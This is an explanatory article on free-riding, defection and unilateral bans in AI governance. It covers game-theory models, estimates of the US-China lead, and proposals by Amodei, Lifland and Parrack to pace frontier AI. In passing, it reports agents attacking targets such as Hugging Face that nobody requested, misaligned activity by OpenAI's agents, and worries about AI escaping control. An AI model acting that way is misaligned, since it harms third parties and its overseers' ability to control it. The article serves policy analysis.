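# Free-riding and defection in international AI governance, and how a unilateral ban on advanced AI would fare

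## Free-riding, defection and the kinds of ban at issue

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it. Defection means advancing artificial intelligence (AI) while others hold back, either by refusing to join an agreement or by secretly breaking it. Both matter in AI governance (the laws, treaties and company policies that shape how people build and use AI) because AI's gravest risks cross borders, while national laws mostly apply only inside the country that passes them.

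Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt or slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Others want to ban only superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Either measure is a unilateral ban if a country or firm adopts it without a matching commitment from its rivals. The rivals then benefit from any safety the ban produces without restricting their own development, and they may take the lead.

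In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders asked laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of anything stronger than GPT-4, then the best model from the American company OpenAI. The philosopher Tim Juvshik raised the same worry about this pause, pointing out that no mechanism existed to enforce it and that a company that ignored it could get ahead while still benefiting from everyone else's caution.

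### Why lower risk is a public good

Economists call a good public when it is nonrival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and typically also nonexcludable, meaning nobody can stop others from using it. The classic example, which Whiteside (2009) repeats in a review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, is a lighthouse. The light warns every ship, including those whose owners did not pay for it.

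A lower chance of an AI catastrophe fits the definition of a public good well. If one country stops a dangerous training run, people in Brazil and Denmark are both safer, and neither group's safety reduces the other's. The country that stopped also cannot withhold the benefit from countries that carried on. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats AI safety as a public good, as does the statement from a 2024 expert meeting in Venice, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

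Juvshik calls AI itself a public good too, but this seems wrong for most frontier models, since their owners can charge for access and turn customers away. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that collective action tends to be easier with excludable goods, because suppliers can limit their use to those who have paid. A laboratory has no way to sell the safety that comes from not building a powerful model, because it can't limit that safety to those who pay.

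Juvshik illustrates the temptation to free-ride with the example of a subway. Every resident gains if the city has one, yet each does best by letting the others pay. In the same way, China and Japan could continue their own AI programmes while the United States bore the burden of strict federal rules.

How much a country can gain by free-riding depends on how one country's restraint adds to another's. With greenhouse gases, every tonne counts, whoever emits it. With some other goods, the least careful country sets the level for all, as when a disease survives in the one place that failed to contain it. AI restraint could resemble either. If the main danger comes from whoever reaches some threshold first, a halt by the leading country postpones it for everybody. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates roughly this situation. In its model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the probability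 of global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a pause by both rivals cuts it to 27%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate free-riding clearly, since the follower gets nearly all the safety benefit without pausing. If instead a second developer is close behind and just as dangerous, a unilateral halt delays the danger only briefly and produces little benefit to share. The objection to the ban is then that it is futile, rather than that it is unfair.

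### Staying out, cheating and undercutting

A country that openly stays outside an agreement breaks no promise. It may free-ride without defecting. New Zealand, for example, has no frontier laboratory to shut but still gains from restraint elsewhere. A country that has such laboratories, declines to sign and keeps training both free-rides and defects.

A party that signs an agreement and then trains AI in secret does more harm to the others than one that refuses to sign, because the others keep restraining themselves without knowing they should reconsider. This makes verification, the means by which parties check that others keep their word, important. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with climate change and other failures of coordination, names the difficulty of verifying software and the lack of a global authority as obstacles to enforcement in AI. A party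 can also join in good faith and later leave. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of one administration negotiating safety standards and its successor abandoning them.

Undercutting is more like running a tax haven. A government offers looser rules to attract laboratories, researchers or data centres from stricter countries. It may want only the investment, and have no AI ambitions of its own and no wish to see the agreement fail. Inspectors would not help much, because nothing is hidden. A rule that applies to the firm or product across borders would help more than one that covers only activity on a country's own soil.

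### What a ban can forbid

People use the word "ban" for measures that differ a good deal in who pays and who gains.

The most direct kind of ban prohibits developing systems above some level of capability, such as superintelligence. Today's products stay on sale, so consumers lose little at first. The losses fall on the developers closest to the limit, their investors, and anyone who would have benefited from the forbidden systems, such as patients waiting for a cure. The whole world benefits from the lower risk. Such a ban is hard to apply because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

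A limit on training compute is meant to avoid this problem. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, and regulators can set a ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The ceiling restricts large developers, while everyone shares the reduction in risk and smaller developers below the ceiling also gain ground on the large ones. Inspectors might be able to count the advanced chips that large runs need. But each year developers can get more capability from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released 22 months later. On Epoch's index of capabilities, GPT-4 scores about 126 and DeepSeek-R1 about 139. A 2023 law capping training compute at GPT-4's level would therefore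 have allowed DeepSeek-R1, a clearly better model that used about a fifth of the limit.

A ban on use or sale, by contrast, mostly benefits the country that imposes it, where children, patients or workers avoid the harm legislators wanted to prevent. That country's users go without the product, and sellers lose one market. The developer can keep training models and sell them elsewhere, so global risk barely changes unless the lost market is large. Foreigners therefore have little to free-ride on.

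A ban on building data centres imposes costs on landowners, construction firms, the local tax base and developers, who must find another site. Neighbours who object to the noise or the demand for electricity benefit whatever happens next. Undercutting matters most for the rest of the world, which benefits only if nobody builds the same capacity elsewhere.

Finally, a firm can halt its own work. Its shareholders and staff bear all the losses, and some of its customers and recruits go to competitors. Everyone, including those competitors, shares any safety benefit. A firm or government can also make a halt partial or temporary. *Pausing* means stopping capability gains for a time, *pacing* means deliberately developing more slowly, and *racing* means developing at full speed.

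### Two games

Game theorists reduce the problem to two players with two choices each. Say that countries A and B can each hold back or advance. Each then faces four possible payoffs:

- the reward (R), if both hold back
- the temptation (T), for advancing while the other holds back
- the sucker's payoff (S), for holding back while the other advances
- the punishment (P), if both advance

The following numbers are invented. A country that holds back loses 3 units of growth, and its restraint gives *both* countries 2 units of safety. If both hold back, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one holds back, it gets 2 − 3 = −1, while its rival gets 2 without giving up any growth. If both advance, each gets 0. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

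| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A advances** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Joint restraint (top left) is not an equilibrium, because A can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by advancing. The two mixed cells are not equilibria either, because the country holding back can raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by advancing too. If both advance (bottom right), a country that switched to restraint would drop from 0 to −1, so neither gains by changing its choice. This is the only equilibrium, although both countries would prefer joint restraint.

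This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, defined by the ordering T > R > P > S. Trusting B does not change A's best choice, because advancing is worth exactly 1 more to A than holding back, whatever probability A assigns to B's restraint. Barrett (1999), writing on international cooperation, observes that when the players meet only once, the lack of a central authority is fatal to the collective good.

In a variant of this example, restraint produces safety only when both countries practise it, and each then gets the same 4 units as before. Holding back still reduces a country's payoff by 3, so joint restraint is still worth 1 to each. Advancing is worth 0 whatever the other does, and holding back alone is worth −3. A therefore does better to match B, holding back if B holds back (1 against 0) and advancing if B advances (0 against −3).

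Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. Its ordering is R > T ≥ P > S, and it has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint advance. Which one the countries reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 to A, which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%. Two countries that both want the agreement can therefore fail to reach it because each is only 70% sure the other will hold back.

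Neither version so far accounts for power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* distinguishes free-riding from race dynamics, in which competitive pressure itself undermines safety. To see why the difference matters, suppose that a country which advances alone also takes an amount *d* from its rival, in territory, trade or military advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, this only strengthens the incentive to advance. In the stag hunt, the temptation rises from 0 to *d*, and once *d* is greater than 1, it exceeds the reward. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances that would have been enough before no longer are.

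The same technology can give rise to both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose that building them costs 1 and lets a sole builder take 2 from the other side. Each side then gets 1 if it alone builds, 0 if neither builds, −1 if both build and −2 if only the other builds, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Firing the weapons at a country that can retaliate is a stag hunt in the essay's numbers, with payoffs of 0 if neither side strikes, −2 for striking first, −4 if both strike and −5 for being struck first. Which game AI rivals are playing is disputed. In both that essay and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium on superintelligence, the answer depends heavily on how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be.

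### Who leads in December 2026

Payoffs also depend on who is ahead. The *leader* is the country or firm with the most capable AI, and a *follower* is one trying to catch up. American laboratories lead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

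The best Chinese models are now mostly open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap between open-weight models and the leading ones. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index designed for comparisons over time, against 368 for the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

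Three months is at the low end of the published figures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag of open models at about 4.4 months in September, measured by the length of task that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and placed it about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking skills than Raschka's overall figure. However, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on one index when it went on sale in October, only three points below the top American model.

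Some of this spread comes from how the lag is measured. Laboratories release models in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lag in months depends on whether one counts from the leader's model just above that score or the one just below. Raschka counts from the first model to match or exceed the follower, which gives the shorter lag. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could already pay to use it. All these comparisons use public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

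Three to eight months is therefore a fair summary of the public gap, measured while the leader is still advancing. *Catch-up time* is how long a leader that stopped completely would stay ahead of a follower that continued. It could be shorter or longer than the current gap, depending on how fast the follower can advance without new American models to learn from.

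## The case that a country or firm that stops alone is overtaken

Some critics of a unilateral ban argue that it hands the lead to whoever keeps developing AI. Many of them agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they think a country that acts alone stops only its own laboratories, which may well be the more careful ones, and leaves the dangerous work to a rival.

The argument has five steps:

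1. Rivals carry on, because the ban doesn't bind them and the lead is now easier to win.
2. Investors, researchers and data centres move to wherever the work is still legal.
3. A rival passes the country that stopped, and uses its better AI to win customers and build weapons.
4. AI speeds up AI research, so the new leader pulls away faster than anyone can catch up.
5. The country that stopped loses its say over how the world builds AI, including how safely.

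### Why rivals would carry on, and what they would gain

A unilateral ban doesn't bind rivals, so anyone who expects them to stop too needs to explain why they would. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) expect other nations to use any new American limits to catch up or even race ahead. They think a signed treaty would do little better, because states cheat when their security or prosperity is under threat.

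Thierer had earlier made a similar case against the pause that researchers proposed in 2023. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole wrote in *Stop the AI Pause* that advocates of a unilateral halt overlook how it might erode the advantages that democracies already have over China. As a historical example, they cite the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with them. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, published the article and has since published a softer view. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands allows for a slowdown but wants the United States to get serious about securing matching restraint from China.

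Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential early version of the argument in 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this passage as the essence of the racing view. Aschenbrenner also thought that any agreement to hold back would be unstable, because either side could break out of it too easily and the first to do so might win outright. On this view a unilateral ban is even worse, because the rival can continue without breaking an agreement.

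American politicians of both parties say similar things. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect and criticise other examples in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

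A country or firm that stops alone is expected to lose customers first. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Leavy says China already leads in the second, citing three billion downloads in six months for the Chinese model Qwen. Much of the developing world is adopting Chinese AI as a result. This is good evidence that people will use a Chinese alternative, but weaker evidence about the effects of a slowdown, because the downloads came while American laboratories were going at full speed.

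In this argument, influence over AI goes to whoever has the customers. The White House's AI Action Plan, as quoted by Arbel and Tokson, states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Anthropic argues in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead because leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI. This is perhaps the most uncomfortable step for people worried about safety, since a country that banned AI to make the world more careful might lose its means of persuading others to be careful.

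### Where the work would go

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has published a warning that overly restrictive American rules could drive talent and investment abroad, possibly to rivals. Leahy and Alfour make a more detailed version of this argument in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. They oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States because they think it would fail to achieve its purpose.

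Laboratories that could not build data centres would spend the money on better algorithms, which would let existing data centres run stronger models. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the original training of GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000, while an equivalent model now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less. American companies could also build new data centres in the United Arab Emirates or even China. The ban would not restrain Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which openly aims at superintelligence.

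Leahy and Alfour call such a ban "unilateral disarmament". Chips and current AI systems are useful in war, science and business, so a country that gives them up alone becomes weaker. Leahy and Alfour would prefer an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined. But they say it is good for a country to ban superintelligence itself unilaterally, an exception that depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence.

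How much AI development would move abroad depends on whether the ban covers companies' foreign operations. If it does, companies couldn't escape it by moving their data centres, and researchers would have to resign and join a foreign firm to continue their work, which some would do. Leahy and Alfour point out that employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have already returned to China to join or start companies. They left without a ban, though, so these cases don't show how many more would leave because of one. A host country would also need advanced chips, which American export controls restrict.

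### Amodei's position on China

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a version of the view that a country or firm that stops alone will be overtaken, but he also asks the industry to slow down. His position changed considerably during 2026.

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the method for building powerful AI was too simple to suppress. He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to do the same without some means of enforcement. In June he described AI models as tools of national strategic importance, and The Decoder noted that he framed cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies against autocracies.

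By September, Amodei wanted to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Amodei also thought that researchers could now put extra time to good use, whereas in 2023 the models had been too weak for a pause to teach anyone much.

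According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), however, he also says in the essay that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead, take the safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and become able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

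In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation to pace the frontier but still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Then, on 6 December, he backed a conditional pause. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he said that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China" if there were one. He rated the chances as "very low", particularly of keeping such a pause in place for long, but added that "we should try". AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause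 AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thought a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. He considered a global slowdown more realistic. In that scenario, democracies would regulate their own laboratories while chip controls and tighter security held China back. China would also slow itself a little, because AI is a political threat to the Party, and the two sides would negotiate restraint on a few matters such as the worst military uses.

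Within a year, Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to urging one, and from calling a pause undesirable to supporting one if China joined. The November essay only partly explains the second change. A verified pause that included China would remove the worry that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first. But it would delay the benefits of AI, so he presumably now thinks the extra safety is worth some delay. He still thinks democracies must not stop while China continues.

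The first official reactions were not encouraging. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about Amodei's comments on 8 December, called for a global governance framework "based on broad consensus". In the quoted remarks she neither accepted nor refused a pause. President Trump has rejected calls for one, saying it would give China an edge. Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed in September saw the American debate about slowing down as an attempt to contain China. This is understandable, because Amodei's plan relies on holding China back.

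### When one laboratory stops

The overtaking argument is probably stronger for firms than for countries, because a firm's closest competitors are closer to it in capability. Arbel and Tokson observe that the leading laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month. They also report a common industry view that users treat models as interchangeable and switch according to cost and convenience. They argue from this that no firm can keep a lead for long. But it also means that a firm that stopped improving its models could lose customers quickly, and the competitor taking them might be just as close to building something dangerous.

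Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure not to slow down. When Martin wrote, in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell that week, after the heads of the main laboratories called for a slowdown. Anthropic went public in November, so its shareholders can now sell on the day it announces a halt.

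The effect on staff is less clear. Researchers who want to build the most capable models would have a reason to leave a laboratory that stopped building them. But Amodei reports that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that other companies took an interest in these practices after losing a few candidates over them. This is his own account of a company that was still building frontier models, and it may not hold for one that had stopped.

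Firms can recover after falling behind. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to take the lead. By 2026, Martin listed Google among the top four American AI companies. Google had never stopped working on AI, though, so its recovery doesn't show whether a firm could catch up after a halt.

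### Whether a lead is decisive and lasting

If countries can recover in the same way, being overtaken is damaging but bearable. The most alarming form of the argument therefore depends on the winner gaining what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing the race is much less frightening if the winner lacks this advantage, because the others could resist together and might eventually catch up.

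Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough to dominate a rival. If AI capabilities were numbered by level, people who favour racing seem to assume that at some level the leader could dominate a rival just one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it plausible that domination would take a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Such a gap is hard to open because methods spread to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's release itself helped competitors by proving that the approach was worth pursuing.

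Followers can also copy a leader directly. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges, made through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, that it attributes to distillation by three Chinese companies. Governments can steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level reliably keeps out a determined and well-resourced state, and AI companies generally reach level two or three. A government that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

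All of this would apply to China too if it took the lead. If America had stopped, it could copy Chinese models, or just download them while they remain open-weight. But the same leaks have helped to keep Chinese developers close, which makes it easier for China to overtake America in the first place. Some leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and know-how that nobody can pick up from a paper, and think that AI models are easier to imitate.

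Stefan Bauschard complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say what China would lead in. China might have the best robots while America has the best cyber defences. A better model also doesn't produce drones by itself, because somebody has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units that will fly them. He also worries that a very large American lead would make Beijing think its time to act was running out, and might provoke an attack. But even though he rejects the idea of a decisive lead, Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, because America needs AI for defence and to compete economically.

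The best reply to these doubts is that AI-driven research could turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose a follower is six months behind and both countries gain one unit of capability a month, so the gap is six units. The leader's AI then begins to do much of the research, and the leader starts gaining five units a month. The follower takes six months to reach the same point, and by then the leader is 30 units ahead. This example uses invented numbers and ignores copying, but it shows how a gap like the one between levels 15 and 30 could open without the follower falling further behind in time.

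Arbel and Tokson answer that a lasting advantage would need growth to stay exponential, whereas technologies normally meet diminishing returns. Hardware and electricity would limit the leader, and followers would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. They wrote this in May 2026, before most of the acceleration that Amodei describes, which counts against their answer. They may still be right about the long run, but a temporary lead could be enough if the leader used it to disable its rival. To do that, the leader would have to overcome nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to any network, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could. On present evidence a decisive lead is possible, but it depends on further assumptions about how long research will keep accelerating and how fast software can be turned into military force.

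The overtaking argument also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Bauschard notes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet treats it as an obedient tool of the state when discussing China. Leahy and Alfour make an exception for superintelligence because they consider it uncontrollable, and therefore a threat to whichever country builds it. In their view, a country that gives it up alone loses nothing it could have used. If they are right, the overtaking argument holds against limits on chips, data centres and useful models, but largely fails against a ban that covers only superintelligence. A rival that believes it can control superintelligence would still have a reason to build it, and the country with the ban would share the consequences.

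## The case that the leader can afford to slow down alone for a limited time

The overtaking argument is strongest against a permanent stop. A leading country can also slow down, or stop for some months, and speed up again before its rival catches up. People who favour this approach think the leader can use some of its lead time for safety, so they ask how long the lead is, how much of it each safety measure would use, and how much risk that would remove.

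Amodei accepts the basic idea when he says that democracies can slow down by the amount of their lead. The idea applies mainly to a government that can restrict all of its country's laboratories at once. A single laboratory has a much smaller lead, because its domestic competitors are close behind.

### What safety rules cost

In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argued that the safety rules then under discussion were far too light to erase America's lead. He started from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he thought amounted to a lead of one to two years. Two of the best-known bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly asked the largest companies to publish safety policies, avoid retaliating against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell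 the government if they could.

Alexander estimated the cost of the testing from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work on perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at the laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to nearer 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America could train a model ten times the size of China's best before these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times the size afterwards.

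The compute figure has held up fairly well. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the United States at 77% of total compute capacity and China at 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly seven to one. Planned spending still favors the United States too. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the four main American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. A rule that imposes a 2% burden is as trivial with a seven-to-one lead as with a ten-to-one lead.

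Alexander's conversion of compute into time has held up less well. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, a sevenfold one should be worth nearly as much, but the public gap is only three to eight months. The likely reason, which he gives himself, is that most advances in one country soon spread to the other, or the other steals them. America can therefore slow down for less time than its advantage in chips would imply.

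The bigger limitation is that he estimated only the cost of paperwork and testing. He left out a full pause, reasoning that most people who want one want it to be mutual. Proposals have since become far more expensive. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. That share is 64% in their example company. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year's delay before the intelligence explosion, the period when AI sharply speeds up its own development.

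A cut from 64% to 15% is a far larger burden than 2%. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If both had been spending 64% of their compute on research and only the American laboratory cut its share to 15%, it would have about 18% less research compute than the Chinese one. So Alexander was right about the rules whose cost he estimated, but his result doesn't apply to a serious slowdown. He acknowledged that much stronger rules might one day slow American AI enough to make the worry about China relevant. He also thought chip sales mattered far more than safety rules, since unrestricted exports could cut the American advantage to about two to one.

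### Spending compute instead of time

Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, nevertheless thinks America could stay ahead while pacing its AI research. Under his proposal, laboratories would run research below maximum speed but continue to sell and use AI. He argues that America's lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is roughly the square root of the increase in compute, because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of discovery. An American laboratory that had used up part of its lead could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's research with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. In the example above, the cap would have to be about 18% instead of 15%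 to match the Chinese laboratory.

Parrack adds that even if Chinese and American AI were equal in quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, which would let it put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. If China has one unit of compute to America's nine, and each uses half a unit for research, America has 8.5 units left for other uses and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This is a good answer to the fear of parity but a weaker one to the fear of falling behind, since nine copies of a worse model may be no match for one copy of a better one.

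Parrack also suggests that pacing might not delay the leader overall. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. But the evidence comes mostly from one company in one bad year, and a laboratory that paces itself could also have accidents.

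His third argument is that if China can copy a model's weights overnight, the United States has no real lead to protect, and moving faster just produces better models to steal. A slower pace would give laboratories time to improve their security. Alexander makes a similar point about SB 53, which requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models.

### Pausing first and then negotiating

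The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants to use the lead much more ambitiously. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated in August that America was four to eight months ahead in raw capability. But Lifland and his colleagues thought China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

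They listed several ways to slow down. The simplest was a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The government could instead set how companies divide their compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that they must publish. A third option was to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. A fourth was to have outside assessors estimate each company's risk, which the government could cap. If China looked likely to become dominant, the United States could speed up again.

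In August, some members of the group thought that aggressive pacing would be clearly good straight away, while others thought it would be neutral or only weakly good. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group's position on 1 December was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then "try very hard to negotiate" an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. In that case, it would go as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down as well.

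The unilateral pause Lifland describes is meant to lead to an agreement, and to do some good if it doesn't. Lifland doesn't expect it to solve the problem, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter than that.

By comparison, the measures that Amodei announced or proposed in November use little of the lead. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because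 the rest of its research continues. These estimates are all medians from very wide ranges.

A pause would probably be a more convincing signal than a speech, because the United States would be giving up part of its lead. It could also weaken the American position in the talks that follow, because China would be catching up every month and would have a reason to draw the talks out. The threat to resume development is meant to prevent that. But a government that had just told voters AI was too dangerous to develop might find it hard to restart, and Chinese negotiators would know this.

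### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The time available for talks depends on the estimate that China needs a year to catch up. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* how a six-month lead could last a year.

In Gan's model, the follower's own research adds an amount of capability *a* each month. Diffusion, the passage of methods and knowledge from the leader, also closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. If the gap is *G*, the follower's speed is therefore *a* + *δG*. The follower slows down as the gap narrows because it has less left to copy.

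Suppose the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀. The leader now adds nothing, so the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*)

The solution to this equation is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*

The follower catches up at the time *T* when the gap reaches zero. Setting *G*(*T*) = 0 and rearranging gives e^(*δT*) = 1 + *δG*₀/*a*. The last term is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Calling this ratio *u* and taking natural logarithms gives the catch-up time:

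*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

The catch-up time can be compared with the lead in months if we assume that the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. The follower's speed was then *a* + *δG*₀, so the lead was *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. This ratio is 1 if there is no diffusion, and it rises as diffusion accounts for more of the follower's speed.

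For a six-month lead to last 12 months, the ratio has to be 2, which means that *u* is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the halt. If the follower's own research adds one unit a month, the original gap is 29.5 units, *δ* is about 13%, and the chase goes like this:

| Months after the halt | Gap in units | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
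|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

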